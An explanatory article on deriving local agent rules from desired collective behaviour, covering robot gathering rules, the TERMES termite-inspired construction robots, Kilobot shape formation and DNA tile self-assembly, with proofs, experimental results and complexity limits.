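# Deriving local agent rules from a desired collective behavior, and the limits of doing so

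## The problem of deriving individual rules from a group goal

A multi-agent system is a collection of robots, computers or programs that act separately and influence one another. Its designer usually wants a result from the whole group, such as a finished wall, one agreed value or an even spread over a field. But the designer can only program the individual members, and each member has at most part of the information. Engineers of robot swarms and sensor networks have worked on this problem for decades, and people who deploy fleets of AI agents now face it too.

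The forward problem is to predict what a group will do from the rules its members follow. The inverse problem is to find rules that will produce a desired group behavior. The survey *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) defines the inverse problem first for outcomes already observed, as when a biologist asks which habits of individual ants produce a trail. An engineer's task is harder than the biologist's because the outcome exists only as a description, and there may be no rules that produce it.

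Researchers first studied the forward problem of finding what patterns a given rule makes. In the 1940s Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann began the study of cellular automata, grids of cells in which every cell uses the same rule to update its state from its neighbours' states. *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (Yamins and Nagpal, 2008) recounts that the forward problem remained the main question for decades. The inverse problem, finding a rule that makes a desired pattern, became an engineering programme around 2000 with amorphous computing, which tried to program vast numbers of identical processors scattered over a surface, each communicating only with those nearby. *Programming Methodology for Biologically-Inspired Self-Assembling Systems* (Nagpal, Kondacs and Chang, 2003) described a desired shape in a geometric language and compiled the agents'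 program directly from that description. In the same years engineers of wireless sensor networks coined the term "macro-programming" for writing one program for a whole network. Swarm robotics, which builds groups of simple robots modelled on ants and bees, extended the inverse problem to machines that move.

### Why writing, simulating and adjusting falls short

Most swarm designers have used a method that Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012) call "code-and-fix" in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*. The designer writes a behavior for one robot, runs the swarm in simulation, and revises the behavior based on the result, repeating as needed. The designer is guessing a solution to the inverse problem and checking each guess by solving the forward one.

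Checking each candidate rule takes a lot of work. Vega and Nowzari (2025), who aim to design local behaviors that produce a desired group result, note in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that running the system is often the only way to know what emergent behavior will occur. There are also very many possible rules. Suppose each agent in a row is black or white and sets its next color from its own color and the colors one place to either side. It can meet 8 different neighborhoods, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. If it looks two places to either side, there are 32 neighborhoods and about 4.3 billion rules, and with three places there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ rules.

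A rule that passes its tests may still fail on a larger group. Brambilla and colleagues wanted robots to gather on one of two black patches in a white arena within 1,000 seconds, with no map and no knowledge of where the others were. Each robot wandered at random, stopped on black, and left again with a fixed probability. In a mathematical model of the swarm, ten robots had a 75% chance of success and fifty had less than one chance in ten thousand. The team then changed the rule so that a robot was less likely to leave when more robots were around it, and the predicted chances rose to 95% for ten robots, 79% for twenty and 25% for fifty. In a physics simulation, with arenas that grew with the group, ten robots succeeded in 100 runs out of 100, twenty in 53 and fifty in 2. The model had left out interference between robots, which lose time avoiding collisions and block the patch when they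 stop. Ten real robots succeeded in ten runs out of ten, so that test alone would have suggested the design was finished.

Casadei (2026), in *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that designers have the resources to simulate only a limited range of environments, while the possible combinations of group size, layout, disturbance and adversary are unlimited. The lack of resources is arguably the smaller problem.

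The larger problem is that trial and error cannot show that a goal is impossible for a given kind of agent, because even after a thousand failed rules, the next one might work. Yamins and Nagpal point out that some group tasks have no solution, given what the agents can compute and sense. For patterns along a line, they prove which ones are unsolvable.

### Agents, specifications, rules and compilers

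An agent is any member of the group that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a processor or a program. Its local information is whatever it remembers, senses nearby or receives in messages. *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures* (2026) studies agents that build networks out of line segments. Each agent measures and builds only within its "radius of vision", so it has no access to the whole structure unless the structure fits inside that radius.

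A global specification states what the whole group must achieve but rarely fixes the position of every member. Belta (2008), in *Abstractions for Planning and Control of Robotic Swarms*, describes a swarm by a few features, such as its center, shape and size, and joins statements about them with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". One specification requires that the swarm eventually have its center in a given region and be below a given size, and stay that way. In a simulation, Belta steered a swarm of 100 robots through a tunnel by controlling the five numbers that define an ellipse around nearly all of them.

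A local rule is a program that an agent follows using only its local information. Yamins and Nagpal give the simplest version, a look-up table that lists the state an agent should adopt next for every neighborhood it can find itself in. A global-to-local compiler takes a global specification and outputs local rules that achieve it, or reports that it cannot. Yamins and Nagpal's compiler also takes limits on the agents' memory and range of view as input, and keeps the rule within them.

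### Timing, faults, and two kinds of promise

Synchronous agents act in shared rounds with bounded delays. For example, if night guards must phone in every hour, a missed call suggests that something is wrong. Asynchronous agents may be delayed for any finite time. In a chess game played by post, a player who has heard nothing for a month cannot tell whether the opponent is slow or has quit.

Agents also fail. An agent with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, like a guard who reports "all clear" to one colleague and a break-in to another. Timing and faults together matter enough that *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2026) has separate chapters on synchronous, Byzantine and asynchronous agreement, the last of which is an impossibility proof.

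A designer's promises about a system also come in two kinds. A safety property says that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. Safety requires that the north–south and east–west lights never show green together, and liveness requires that a red light eventually turn green. Lights stuck on red in every direction satisfy the safety property but violate the liveness property. An observer who sees both lights green at once knows that safety has been violated, but no wait at a red light is long enough to prove that it will never change.

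### Ten robots that must gather

Suppose ten identical robots on a straight track must gather at one spot. They have no memory, send no messages and act in synchronous rounds. In each round every robot moves to the average position of the robots it can see, itself included:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m}{m}$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the current positions of the $m$ robots within the moving robot's sight range $V$, including its own, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the position it moves to.

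If the range covers the whole track, all ten robots compute the same average and jump to it in the first round. *COME TOGETHER* (Barel, Manor and Bruckstein, 2019), a survey of gathering rules, shows that gathering in one round depends on the robots' ability to count. A robot that cannot count might add up its displacements to all the others and move by a fixed fraction $\sigma$ of the sum. That rule multiplies every robot's displacement from the group's center by $1 - \sigma n$ in each round, where $n$ is the number of robots, so the group contracts only if $\sigma$ is below $2/n$. With $\sigma = 0.15$, a group of ten robots gathers, but a group of fourteen spreads farther apart each round.

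Suppose the robots can count but have a range of only one meter, and each moves to the average position of the robots it sees. If five robots start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 meters and five at 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, then after one round five stand at 0.4 and five at 3.4, and they stay there. An average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged, so the left cluster stays at or below 0.8, the right cluster stays at or above 3.0, and the gap between them never falls below 2.2 meters. The same argument works in the plane, using the outline a rubber band would make around each cluster. The robots can't detect the failure, because each one sees only robots at its own position.

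A linked start, in which a chain of robots in sight of one another connects the whole group, is therefore necessary for this rule but not sufficient. *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back" phenomenon* (2021) gives an example with six robots at 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 meters. The robot at 1 has two neighbors behind it and one ahead, so it moves back to 0.75. The robot at 2 likewise moves forward to 2.25, and after a single round the two halves of the group have lost sight of each other.

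Ten robots spaced one meter apart break up more slowly. *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents* (Hegarty and Wedin, 2014) analyzes this case in a mathematically identical model of opinions, in which people average their views with those of like-minded others. The end robots have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward. By the fifth round, the three robots at each end have bunched up enough to pull the third about 1.12 meters away from the fourth, where the two can no longer see each other. After ten rounds, the robots have settled permanently into groups of 3, 4 and 3. From any starting arrangement, the process ends in finite time with any two members either at the same point or more than one range apart, a known result restated in *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026).

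A range of 2.2 meters would link the two clusters, and one of 3.8 meters would let every robot see all the others and gather in one round. For groups that start linked, a better rule makes extra range unnecessary. Ando and colleagues proposed a rule in which each robot heads for the center of the smallest circle around itself and its visible neighbors, but limits its step so as not to lose any of them. For each neighbor, the robot stays inside a circle of diameter $V$ centered halfway between the two. The neighbor does the same, so they cannot end up more than $V$ apart. Barel and colleagues prove that, under this rule, every group that starts linked gathers at a single point in a finite number of rounds. The rule does not help two clusters that are already out of sight of each other.

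Memory helps a robot that saw the other cluster earlier and can return to that place, but it does not reveal robots that nobody has seen. A robot that remembers the group has ten members, but counts only five, could also conclude that the job is unfinished. It would still need a way to search. With memory, it could sweep the track systematically. Without memory, it could wander at random, as the robots of Brambilla and colleagues did. On a track of limited length, members of the two clusters would then almost surely come into view of each other eventually, but there would be only some probability of this happening before a deadline.

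### What to ask of each case

The gathering robots show how much can hide behind the statement that a rule "works". Four questions help to pin it down.

1. What does the specification require? Meeting at a point is a stronger demand than ending up close together. For robots that sense only the direction of the others and move in discrete steps, Barel and colleagues prove only that the group ends up inside a disc, whose radius grows with the square of the number of robots. Their simulations suggest that the true radius grows only in proportion to that number.

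2. What does each agent know? For the ten robots the answer includes the sight range, the ability to count, and the absence of memory and messages. Changing any one of these can change the outcome.

3. What does the result guarantee? It may promise success in one round, in finite time, only in the limit, or only with some probability.

4. Which assumptions does the guarantee need? Take two robots that see each other perfectly and move to the midpoint. If they act together, they meet in one round. If they take turns, the gap halves each time and never closes. *A Survey on Open Problems for Mobile Robots* (2011) reports that without synchronous rounds, no rule free of random choices makes memoryless robots gather, unless they have some further ability such as a shared coordinate system. Faults do similar damage. If one of ten robots with full sight crashes away from the meeting point, the other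 nine close a tenth of the remaining distance to it in every round and never arrive, and a Byzantine robot that keeps moving can lead them along the track for as long as it likes.

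## Robots that build a structure from a plan

A rule for gathering fits in one line because the goal is the same wherever the robots start, but building a particular structure takes more information. In Harvard's TERMES project, small climbing robots work without a leader to build a structure that a user has specified. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (2011), gave a compiler for this task and proved that the robots always finish. They extended the method and ran it on three real robots in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014).

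The robots coordinate by stigmergy, meaning that each worker responds to changes others have made in their shared surroundings. *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* (Petersen, 2014) gives the example of a termite that drops soil to start a pillar. A second termite carrying a load may come across the soil and add to it, so the pillar grows without any message between them.

TERMES blocks are passive square boxes, a little wider than the robots. Robots fetch them one at a time from a cache away from the building site. A recognizable marker block shows where construction begins. A robot can climb up or down one block at a time, and can attach a block only to a neighboring site at the level where it is standing. It has no GPS, but because the structure is a grid, it tracks its position by counting the blocks it has crossed since the marker.

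### From a grid of heights to a path

The user supplies a grid of numbers, each giving the height of the stack wanted at that site. If robots filled any vacancy they came across, they would soon create walls they could not climb and holes they could not fill. The compiler therefore looks for a single path over the structure, which all the robots must follow in single file. The path must meet five conditions:

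1. It enters and leaves at the edge of the structure. Robots bring blocks from outside, so they need a way on and a way off.
2. It visits every site exactly once. A site off the path would never get its blocks, and a path that crossed itself would bring robots into conflict over who goes first.
3. The planned height changes by at most one block from each site to the next. Robots cannot manage a bigger step.
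4. No site lies directly between two sites that the path has already visited. Otherwise a robot might have to force a block into a gap exactly one block wide.
5. No site lies directly between two stacks planned to be more than two blocks higher than its own. A robot carrying a block could get stuck in such a corridor.

For a platform three sites wide, three deep and one block high, a path that snakes back and forth along the rows meets all five conditions. A path that spirals inward fails because it ends in the middle, with no way off, and the last block would have to go into a hole with blocks on all four sides.

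The compiler tries each one-block-high site on the edge as a starting point. It extends the path from there one site at a time and backs up whenever no extension satisfies the conditions. Because it tries every possibility, it either finds a path or shows that none exists.

The compiler does all of the global planning offline, before the robots start. Every robot then carries a copy of the whole plan, which consists of the path and the planned height of every stack. The robots have no information about how far the work has progressed, how many other robots there are or what the others are doing. Werfel and colleagues compare the compiler's output to traffic rules, since it does not assign blocks to robots or set a timetable. A Harvard news release, *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014), says that the system needs no supervisor, which is true once building has begun. The robots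 can build a different structure with the same program if they are given a new plan.

### What each robot does

Each robot repeats the following routine:

1. Get a block from the cache and go to the structure.
2. Follow the perimeter clockwise to the entry point, and climb on.
3. Follow the path, checking at each site whether to leave the block there.
4. If the check succeeds, move on to the next site and attach the block to the site just vacated.
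5. Continue along the path, climb off, and start again.

The check in step 3 uses only the map and the heights of three neighboring stacks. Let $h_i$ be the current height at site $i$ and $H_i$ the planned height. A robot carrying a block may leave it at site $i$ if

$$h_i < H_i, \qquad h_{i+1} = h_i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_{i-1} > h_i \ \text{ or } \ h_{i-1} = h_i = H_{i-1}.$$

The plan calls for another block here, the next site is level with this one, and the previous site is either higher than this one, or level with it and finished.

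A small example plan has four sites in a row, with heights 1, 2, 2 and 1. The marker block already occupies site 1, so the robots must add five blocks.

| Trip | Heights at the start of the trip | Where the block goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | site 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | site 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | site 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | site 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | site 3 |

On the second trip the robot reaches site 2, where the plan requires another block. But site 3 is still empty, so a second block at site 2 would leave a drop of two blocks. The check fails, and the robot carries its block on to site 3. On the third trip site 3 has a block, so the robot can place the second block at site 2. On the fourth trip the robot skips site 3 because site 4 is still empty, which would again leave a drop of two blocks. The fifth block completes the plan. At every stage the blocks form a staircase that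 the robots can walk over.

### Why the structure always gets finished

The proof rules out four ways in which the work could fail.

Robots never create a cliff. When a robot adds a block to a stack, the next site is level with the old top, so it ends up one block below the new top. The previous site was either one block above the old top, and is now level with the new top, or level with the old top, and is now one block below the new one.

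The robots also never create a gap they cannot fill. Within any layer, the check forbids placing a block at a site if the previous site still needs one in that layer, so each stretch of blocks grows away from the entrance. The path may turn and run alongside itself, but condition 4 ensures that no site gets boxed in between two earlier ones.

The third possible failure is deadlock, in which blocks are missing but the rule forbids placing any of them. If the rule forbids placing a missing block, the reason can't be that the next stack is too high, because the rule would have prevented robots from raising that stack first. So either the next or the previous stack is too low, or the previous site lacks its own block in this layer. The plan must call for the block that is missing there, since condition 3 excludes cliffs from the plan. If the rule forbids placing that block too, the same argument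 applies to it. Each repetition moves to a lower layer, or back toward the entrance in the same layer, so the argument must end at a block that a robot is allowed to place, which means there was no deadlock.

Finally, robots do not place conflicting blocks, because each check depends only on adjacent sites and robots keep far enough apart that one robot's block cannot change the heights another is checking. The robot behind waits for the one further along.

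The absence of cliffs, gaps and conflicts is a safety property, while completion is a liveness property and also requires robots to keep bringing blocks. Neither property requires the robots to act in synchronous rounds. A slow robot delays those behind it but does not cause errors in the structure.

This local check is enough because every robot follows it. A robot that finds the previous stack higher than the one it stands on can infer a good deal about the stacks it cannot see, because no robot following the rule could have built that stack unless the others were in place.

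### Building time for one robot and for many

Suppose a structure has $N$ blocks, fetching a block takes $L$ time steps, and moving one site or attaching a block takes one step. The path has at least about $2\sqrt{N}-1$ sites, for a staircase that goes straight up and down again, and at most $N$, for a flat platform. A lone robot walks the path once per block, so Werfel and colleagues put its total time between order $N(\sqrt{N}+L)$ and order $N(N+L)$. With $N$ robots that never get in each other's way, the time falls to order $N+L$.

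For 100 blocks and a fetching time of 50 steps, one robot would take roughly 6,900 steps to build the staircase and 15,000 to build the platform, while the ideal team of 100 would take about 150. A real team would fall in between because all the robots share one entrance and have to queue.

### Three real robots

The physical robots are 17.5 cm long and weigh 800 g. Their bricks are foam, 21.5 cm square and 4.5 cm high, and magnets hold them in place. In one demonstration, three robots added the last four bricks of a small castle in 23 minutes. In another, they built an eight-brick trident from scratch in 31 minutes, with one branch for each robot. Neither run had any errors, but both were short.

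In a longer test by Werfel and colleagues, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours, taking about 20 minutes each time. Six errors required a person to put the robot back on the ground and reset it. The causes included dust on a sensor, a fall from the structure and two cases in which the robot misjudged where the structure ended. A person also reloaded the cache after each pickup.

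Small error rates add up quickly in construction. Petersen calculates that an eight-brick staircase takes 116 actions, so if each succeeded 99% of the time, the whole job would succeed with probability $0.99^{116}$, or about 31%. The robots got as far as they did because they detected and corrected many small mistakes, such as poor alignment on a brick, before these became serious.

The proof, however, assumes that any mistake a robot makes is corrected. A badly placed brick can form a cliff that blocks all the robots. The Harvard news release's claim that a broken robot does not affect the others holds for one that stops on the ground, where the others can go around it, but a robot that breaks down on a single-file path can stop the whole project. Petersen acknowledges that risk and leaves error tolerance in the algorithm to future work.

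### Structures that need more than one path

Some exclusions follow directly from the hardware. Every block must rest on the ground or on another block, so roofs and overhangs are impossible. So is a three-block tower standing alone on flat ground, because a robot would have no way up. (*Multi-Agent Collective Construction of General Modular Structures* describes a NASA framework for assembly in space that escapes the restriction to stacked columns, using several types of robot.)

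Other structures that the robots cannot build are harder to spot. *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective* (Deng, Hua and colleagues, 2020) shows two plans that differ at a single site, and the robots can build only one of them. In the unbuildable plan, they could build each site on its own, but every order of work ends with having to place a block between two others, which the robots cannot do. The paper reports that there was no good way to describe which structures have a valid map, apart from finding one.

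A path that splits and merges makes more structures possible, including the trident. A robot that reaches a fork picks a branch at random, and before placing a block it checks all the sites leading into and out of its position. In 2011 the team drew maps of these paths by hand. By 2014 the compiler could find them by assigning a direction of travel between every two neighboring sites. It extends each direction in a straight line to the end of the row, so that the row grows outward from one block. It backtracks if the directions form a loop or leave a site without a usable way in or out. The search can take time exponential in the number of sites. The deadlock proof still holds, because a blocked site always depends on a lower stack, or on an equally high one further upstream, and with no loops this chain of dependencies has to end.

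Branching paths can cause wasted trips. On a single path, a lone robot places a brick every time it climbs onto the structure. When the path branches, the robot can pick a route with no work left and leave still carrying its brick. Deng and colleagues simulated the construction of a 406-brick structure by robots that chose each branch at a fork with equal probability. In one run, robots had to enter the structure almost 200,000 times. Random choices sent most of them through the middle, while the bricks that had to be placed first were at rarely visited edges. When the researchers adjusted the odds at each fork so that no site went too long without visits, the average fell to 1,200 entries, or about three per brick.

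A central controller could send each robot straight to a vacancy. Petersen found that this would not help on a single path. On a 341-brick structure with branches, robots without central control finished the first half with about twice the optimal effort. Progress slowed after about 60% of the structure was built, because the robots' lack of global information matters much more once vacancies are rare. Petersen suggests letting cheap independent robots build most of the structure, with a supervisor to guide the last part.

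Robots that can remove blocks as well as add them can build free-standing towers using temporary staircases. The user marks which part is scaffolding, and the compiler outputs one path for the tower with its stairs and another for the stairs alone. The stairs have two lanes, one up and one down. A robot that reaches the end of the full path still holding its block treats the tower as finished and starts taking the stairs apart from the top. Other robots join in when they also reach the end still holding a block, or when they find a cliff where the path to the tower used to be.

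### Later compilers

The search-based compiler is slow on large structures and slowest on some that cannot be built, because it may have to try an enormous number of maps before it fails. Deng and colleagues stopped it after 24 hours on one family of unbuildable structures. Their replacement starts with the finished structure and removes one site at a time, working backward from the exit. It removes a site only if the site is not between two remaining ones, has a walkable route to the exit through sites already removed, and is not needed to connect the rest to the entrance. Reversing the order of removal gives the map. The new compiler handled structures of up to a million bricks in about a minute on a laptop.

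The researchers prove that any map the newer compiler produces is valid. When it fails to produce one, they believe the structure can't be built, but they support this only with an informal argument. The older compiler's exhaustive search can determine whether a structure can be built, but it may take a long time.

*Robust Robotic Assembly of Reusable Rectangular Blocks* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced square blocks with rectangular ones that overlap like ordinary masonry. Its compiler compares possible layouts and favors those with fewer and shorter vertical seams, which made towers more stable in simulation. The local rule also had to change, and robots now sense up to three grid cells away. Each robot still downloads the map before work begins. In the physical demonstration, one robot built a two-layer, L-shaped staircase.

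*Pinch-Free Orientations of Polyomino Grid Graphs* (Fox and Damian, 2026) gives a method for flat shapes that always succeeds, even if the shape has holes. The method takes time proportional to the number of cells and produces a map of directions between neighboring cells. Following the map keeps the structure connected and never requires a block to go between two others. But the method assumes that robots can reach any empty cell, for example by flying. If they have to come in from the side, some of the orders that the map allows will close an outer ring while the inside is still empty. Every order allowed by the map fails for one shape that robots could build in another order. Which shapes robots can build from the outside under these attachment rules remains an open question.

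## Shapes assembled by a thousand robots and by DNA tiles

TERMES robots carry bricks to a building site, but in other systems the agents are the building material. Small robots crowd together into the outline of a star, or strands of DNA stick to one another and grow into a patterned crystal. A robot can store a picture of the finished shape, but a DNA strand has no memory, so the designer has to encode the shape in the choice of strands.

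### A picture in every robot

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard programmed 1,024 robots to form shapes on a table. Most earlier swarms had fewer than 100 robots, according to Robohub's *Thousand-robot swarm self-assembles into arbitrary shapes* (2014). Each robot, called a Kilobot, is 3.3 cm across and slides on three stiff legs when its two motors vibrate, but it quickly drifts off course. It sends infrared messages to neighbors up to about 10 cm away. It estimates each neighbor's distance from the brightness of the signal but cannot detect which direction the signal came from.

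All the robots run the same program and hold the same picture of the target shape. They start packed together in a group. A person then places four specially programmed seed robots against the group, to mark where the shape should form and which way it should face. The other robots combine three behaviors:

1. Counting distance from the seed. A seed robot broadcasts the value 0, and every other robot takes the smallest value it hears and adds 1. A robot with the value 7 is seven hops from the seed. Engineers call this pattern of values a gradient.
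2. Following the edge. A moving robot watches its distance to the stationary robots beside it, and so travels around the outside of the group.
3. Working out coordinates. The seed robots define the origin. A robot that can measure its distance to three robots with known positions can calculate its own.

Suppose a robot is 5 cm from a neighbor at (0, 0) and 5 cm from another at (6, 0), with coordinates in centimeters. It could be at (3, 4) or at the mirror image, (3, −4). A third neighbor at (0, 8) settles the matter, because its distance would be 5 cm in the first case and about 12.4 cm in the second. A third neighbor on the line through the first two would not help. Real readings are noisy and rarely agree on a single point. Gauci, Nagpal and Rubenstein, in *Programmable Self-Disassembly for Shape Formation in Large-Scale Robot Collectives*, therefore had Kilobots choose the position $p$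 that minimizes

$$\sum_{j} \frac{\big|\,d_j - \lVert p - p_j \rVert\,\big|}{d_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the position of neighbor $j$ and $d_j$ is the measured distance to it. Dividing by $d_j$ gives less weight to distant neighbors, whose readings are less accurate.

Robots on the outside of the waiting group detect that they are on the edge by comparing gradient values with their neighbors. A random few set off at a time to avoid a jam. Each follows the edge of the group to the seed and then moves around the growing shape, calculating its position and checking it against the picture. Once inside the area the picture defines, a robot stops if it is about to leave that area or if it is next to a stationary robot with the same gradient value. The first robot at a new distance from the seed finds no such neighbor, so it continues to the far border of the shape. The next one stops behind it, and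 the layer fills up from there. Robots that arrive later use the stationary ones as reference points.

The TERMES compiler must search for a new path for every plan. The Kilobots need no such search because their program uses the picture of the target shape directly, and Rubenstein's team gave a single proof that the procedure completes any shape in a large class. Each robot stores the whole goal but has almost no information about how much of it the group has achieved.

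### What happened on the table

The full swarm formed two shapes, which the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* identifies as a sea star and the letter K. Each took about 12 hours. The team ran 11 more experiments with smaller groups, and in all 13 experiments the robots completed the shape without anyone recharging or reprogramming them.

To measure accuracy, the team used an overhead camera to compare each robot's true position with the one it had calculated. The two matched well but not perfectly. Every robot relies on its neighbors' estimates, so small errors accumulate with distance from the seed, and some shapes came out warped. In ten runs, about 100 robots formed the same rectangle with similar accuracy but packed themselves differently each time. The team had planned for this variation by using the picture to fix only the outline and leaving the exact places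 inside it open, so a robot slightly out of position does little harm.

The proof of the algorithm uses an idealized model, which left out problems that arose when a thousand robots ran for hours. Queues formed behind slow robots. Moving robots bumped into the waiting group and gave it sharp corners, which caused more collisions. Some motors failed, and some parked robots were pushed out of place but kept broadcasting their old coordinates. A Kilobot has no sensor for either of these last two faults, but it can detect them from its distances to its neighbors, which should change if it is trying to move and stay the same if it is parked. A stuck robot can restart its motors or signal the others to go around it, and a robot that has been pushed can recalculate its position.

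The method can form any connected shape that has no holes and meets some limits that leave room for edge-following. *A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling* (2025) removes the restriction on holes by dividing the shape into ribbons on a hexagonal grid, and supports this with a proof and simulations.

### Carving the shape out of the group

The robots spent much of the 12 hours waiting, since robots that follow an edge in single file can go no faster than the slowest. Gauci and colleagues reversed the procedure. Up to 725 Kilobots started in a dense block with three seed robots in the middle, and all of them computed their coordinates before any moved. Those outside the target shape then left by steering toward or away from a lamp.

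No robot should leave until every robot has found its position, but no robot can see the whole group. The robots therefore use another gradient. A robot without coordinates broadcasts 0, and a robot with coordinates broadcasts one more than the smallest value it hears. If no two robots are more than 20 hops apart, no value can rise above 20 while any robot still lacks coordinates. Once the last robot has them, all the values climb, and a robot that reaches 21 can conclude that every robot is ready. This rule lets one robot hold up all the others. In the starfish run, a robot with a flat battery left two of its neighbors unable to find their positions, and the researchers had to remove those two by hand.

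Assembling a wrench had taken about 6 hours and produced a bent one, while carving produced a nearly straight one in about 40 minutes. The 40 minutes seem to exclude about 50 minutes that the robots first spent finding their positions and confirming that all had done so, but even 90 minutes is a quarter of the assembly time. But carving wastes robots; only 167 of the 725 ended up in the starfish. It also cannot make holes, because the robots inside would have no way out, and it fails for outlines with pockets that robots cannot leave by moving straight toward or away from the lamp.

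### Tiles that stick when enough sides match

A DNA tile can do much less than a Kilobot. It drifts in liquid until it happens to meet a place where it fits. *The Program-Size Complexity of Self-Assembled Squares* (Rothemund and Winfree, 2000) studies such growth in the Tile Assembly Model. A tile is a square with a label on each side, and it cannot rotate. Each label has a strength, usually 1 or 2. Growth starts from one seed tile, with an unlimited supply of every other type. A tile attaches at an empty place if the strengths of the sides that match its neighbors add up to at least 2. A tile with only strength-1 labels therefore needs two matching neighbors at once.

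That requirement lets tiles compute. A counter with three binary digits needs nine tile types. Five of them build a frame: the seed in the bottom right corner, three tiles to its left that each present the digit 0 on top, and one type that stacks into a column above the seed and presents a carry of 1 to its left. Strength-2 labels join the frame, so it can grow on its own. The other four types have only strength-1 labels, and do the adding:

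| Digit from the tile below | Carry from the tile on the right | Digit passed up | Carry passed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first, only the rightmost place in the first row above the frame has neighbors both below and to the right. The neighbor below has the digit 0 and the one to the right has the carry 1, so only the second tile in the table fits. That tile passes a carry of 0 to the left, so the first tile can attach in the next place. The completed row reads 001. In the row above, the rightmost place has a digit of 1 below it and a carry of 1 to its right, so the fourth tile attaches, and the completed row reads 010. The next row reads 011. Each row is the number below it plus one, and the order in which tiles arrive doesn't change the result.

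Counting is useful for construction because it controls size. A plain column of exactly 1,000 tiles needs 1,000 types, since any type that appeared twice would make the column repeat forever. In a more elaborate counter, each row starts only when the one below is finished, and growth stops when the count overflows. With ten binary digits and a starting value of 24, it overflows in row 1,000. This counter needs ten tile types for the starting value, plus a set that is the same for any height.

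### How many types of tile a shape needs

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A comb with a thousand equal teeth has low complexity, and an irregular coastline has high complexity. Soloveichik and Winfree, in *Complexity of Self-Assembled Shapes* (2007), proved that this quantity nearly determines how many types of tile a shape needs, provided that the shape may come out at any scale. If $K$ is the complexity of the shape and $n$ is the smallest number of tile types that produces it and nothing else, then

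$$a_0 K + b_0 \;\le\; n \log n \;\le\; a_1 K + b_1,$$

where the four constants are the same for every shape.

The lower limit holds because anyone with the list of tiles can simulate their growth on a computer and print the result. The list and the simulator together are therefore a program that outputs the shape, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. Soloveichik and Winfree encode a set of $n$ tile types in $4n\lceil \log_2 4n \rceil + 16n$ bits, which is 5,200 bits for 100 types. A set of 100 types therefore cannot produce a shape whose shortest program is longer than 5,200 bits plus the fixed length of the simulator.

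The argument applies to every compiler, because it does not depend on how the designer found the tiles. It also applies to robots. If a group of robots with a known program and starting arrangement always produces the same shape, a computer can simulate them. The program, the data the robots carry and the starting arrangement must therefore together contain at least as much information as the shape's shortest description, apart from a constant. A compiler can move that information around and remove redundancy, but it cannot produce an irregular shape from a short rule alone.

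For the upper limit, Soloveichik and Winfree built a compiler that replaces each square of the shape with a large block of tiles. The tiles of the first block encode a program that lists the squares of the shape, and as the block grows, its rows carry out the program step by step, much as the counter's rows add one. The result is a branching route that reaches every square. Each block passes instructions to the next ones and determines which of its sides new blocks start from. The blocks have to be large enough to hold the computation, so a slow program needs huge ones. A large copy of a shape can therefore need fewer types of tile than a small one.

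This compiler always finds a tile set that works, but no compiler can always find the smallest one. If one could, a short program could go through shapes one by one, use the smallest tile sets to estimate their complexity, and print the first shape that needs at least a million bits to describe. That program would itself describe the shape in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. If the size of the shape is fixed in advance, a computer can in principle find the smallest set, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

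### Tiles in the laboratory

Woods, Doty and colleagues, in *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (2019), made 355 types of tile, each a single strand of DNA with four binding regions. Mixing about 100 of them in a test tube implements one of $2^{44}$ possible six-bit circuits. A seed made of folded DNA carries the input. The tiles grow from the seed into a long, thin tube, and each new layer applies the circuit again. As in the counter, four tile types represent one logic gate, one for each pair of inputs. To reduce errors, the team's compiler replaces each of these t
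iles with four smaller ones and chooses DNA sequences that bind about equally strongly.

The team held the mixture near 51 °C for a day or more. At that temperature a strand tends to stay attached if two of its regions match and to fall off if only one does. They built 21 circuits, including one that sorts bits and one that counts to 63, and all of them worked on the first try. They found 1,419 errors in about 4.6 million attachments, or 0.03%, but only 61% of the seeds grew tubes.

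An error rate of 0.03% per tile, though low for chemistry, is high for a computation. If errors are independent, half of all assemblies will contain at least one by the time they reach about 2,250 tiles, and later layers copy the mistake. In one sorting run, a single wrong bit produced an extra stripe. The blocks in Soloveichik and Winfree's construction would take far more than 2,250 tiles. Woods and colleagues grew patterns on a tube of fixed width, so the general method for building shapes remains untested.

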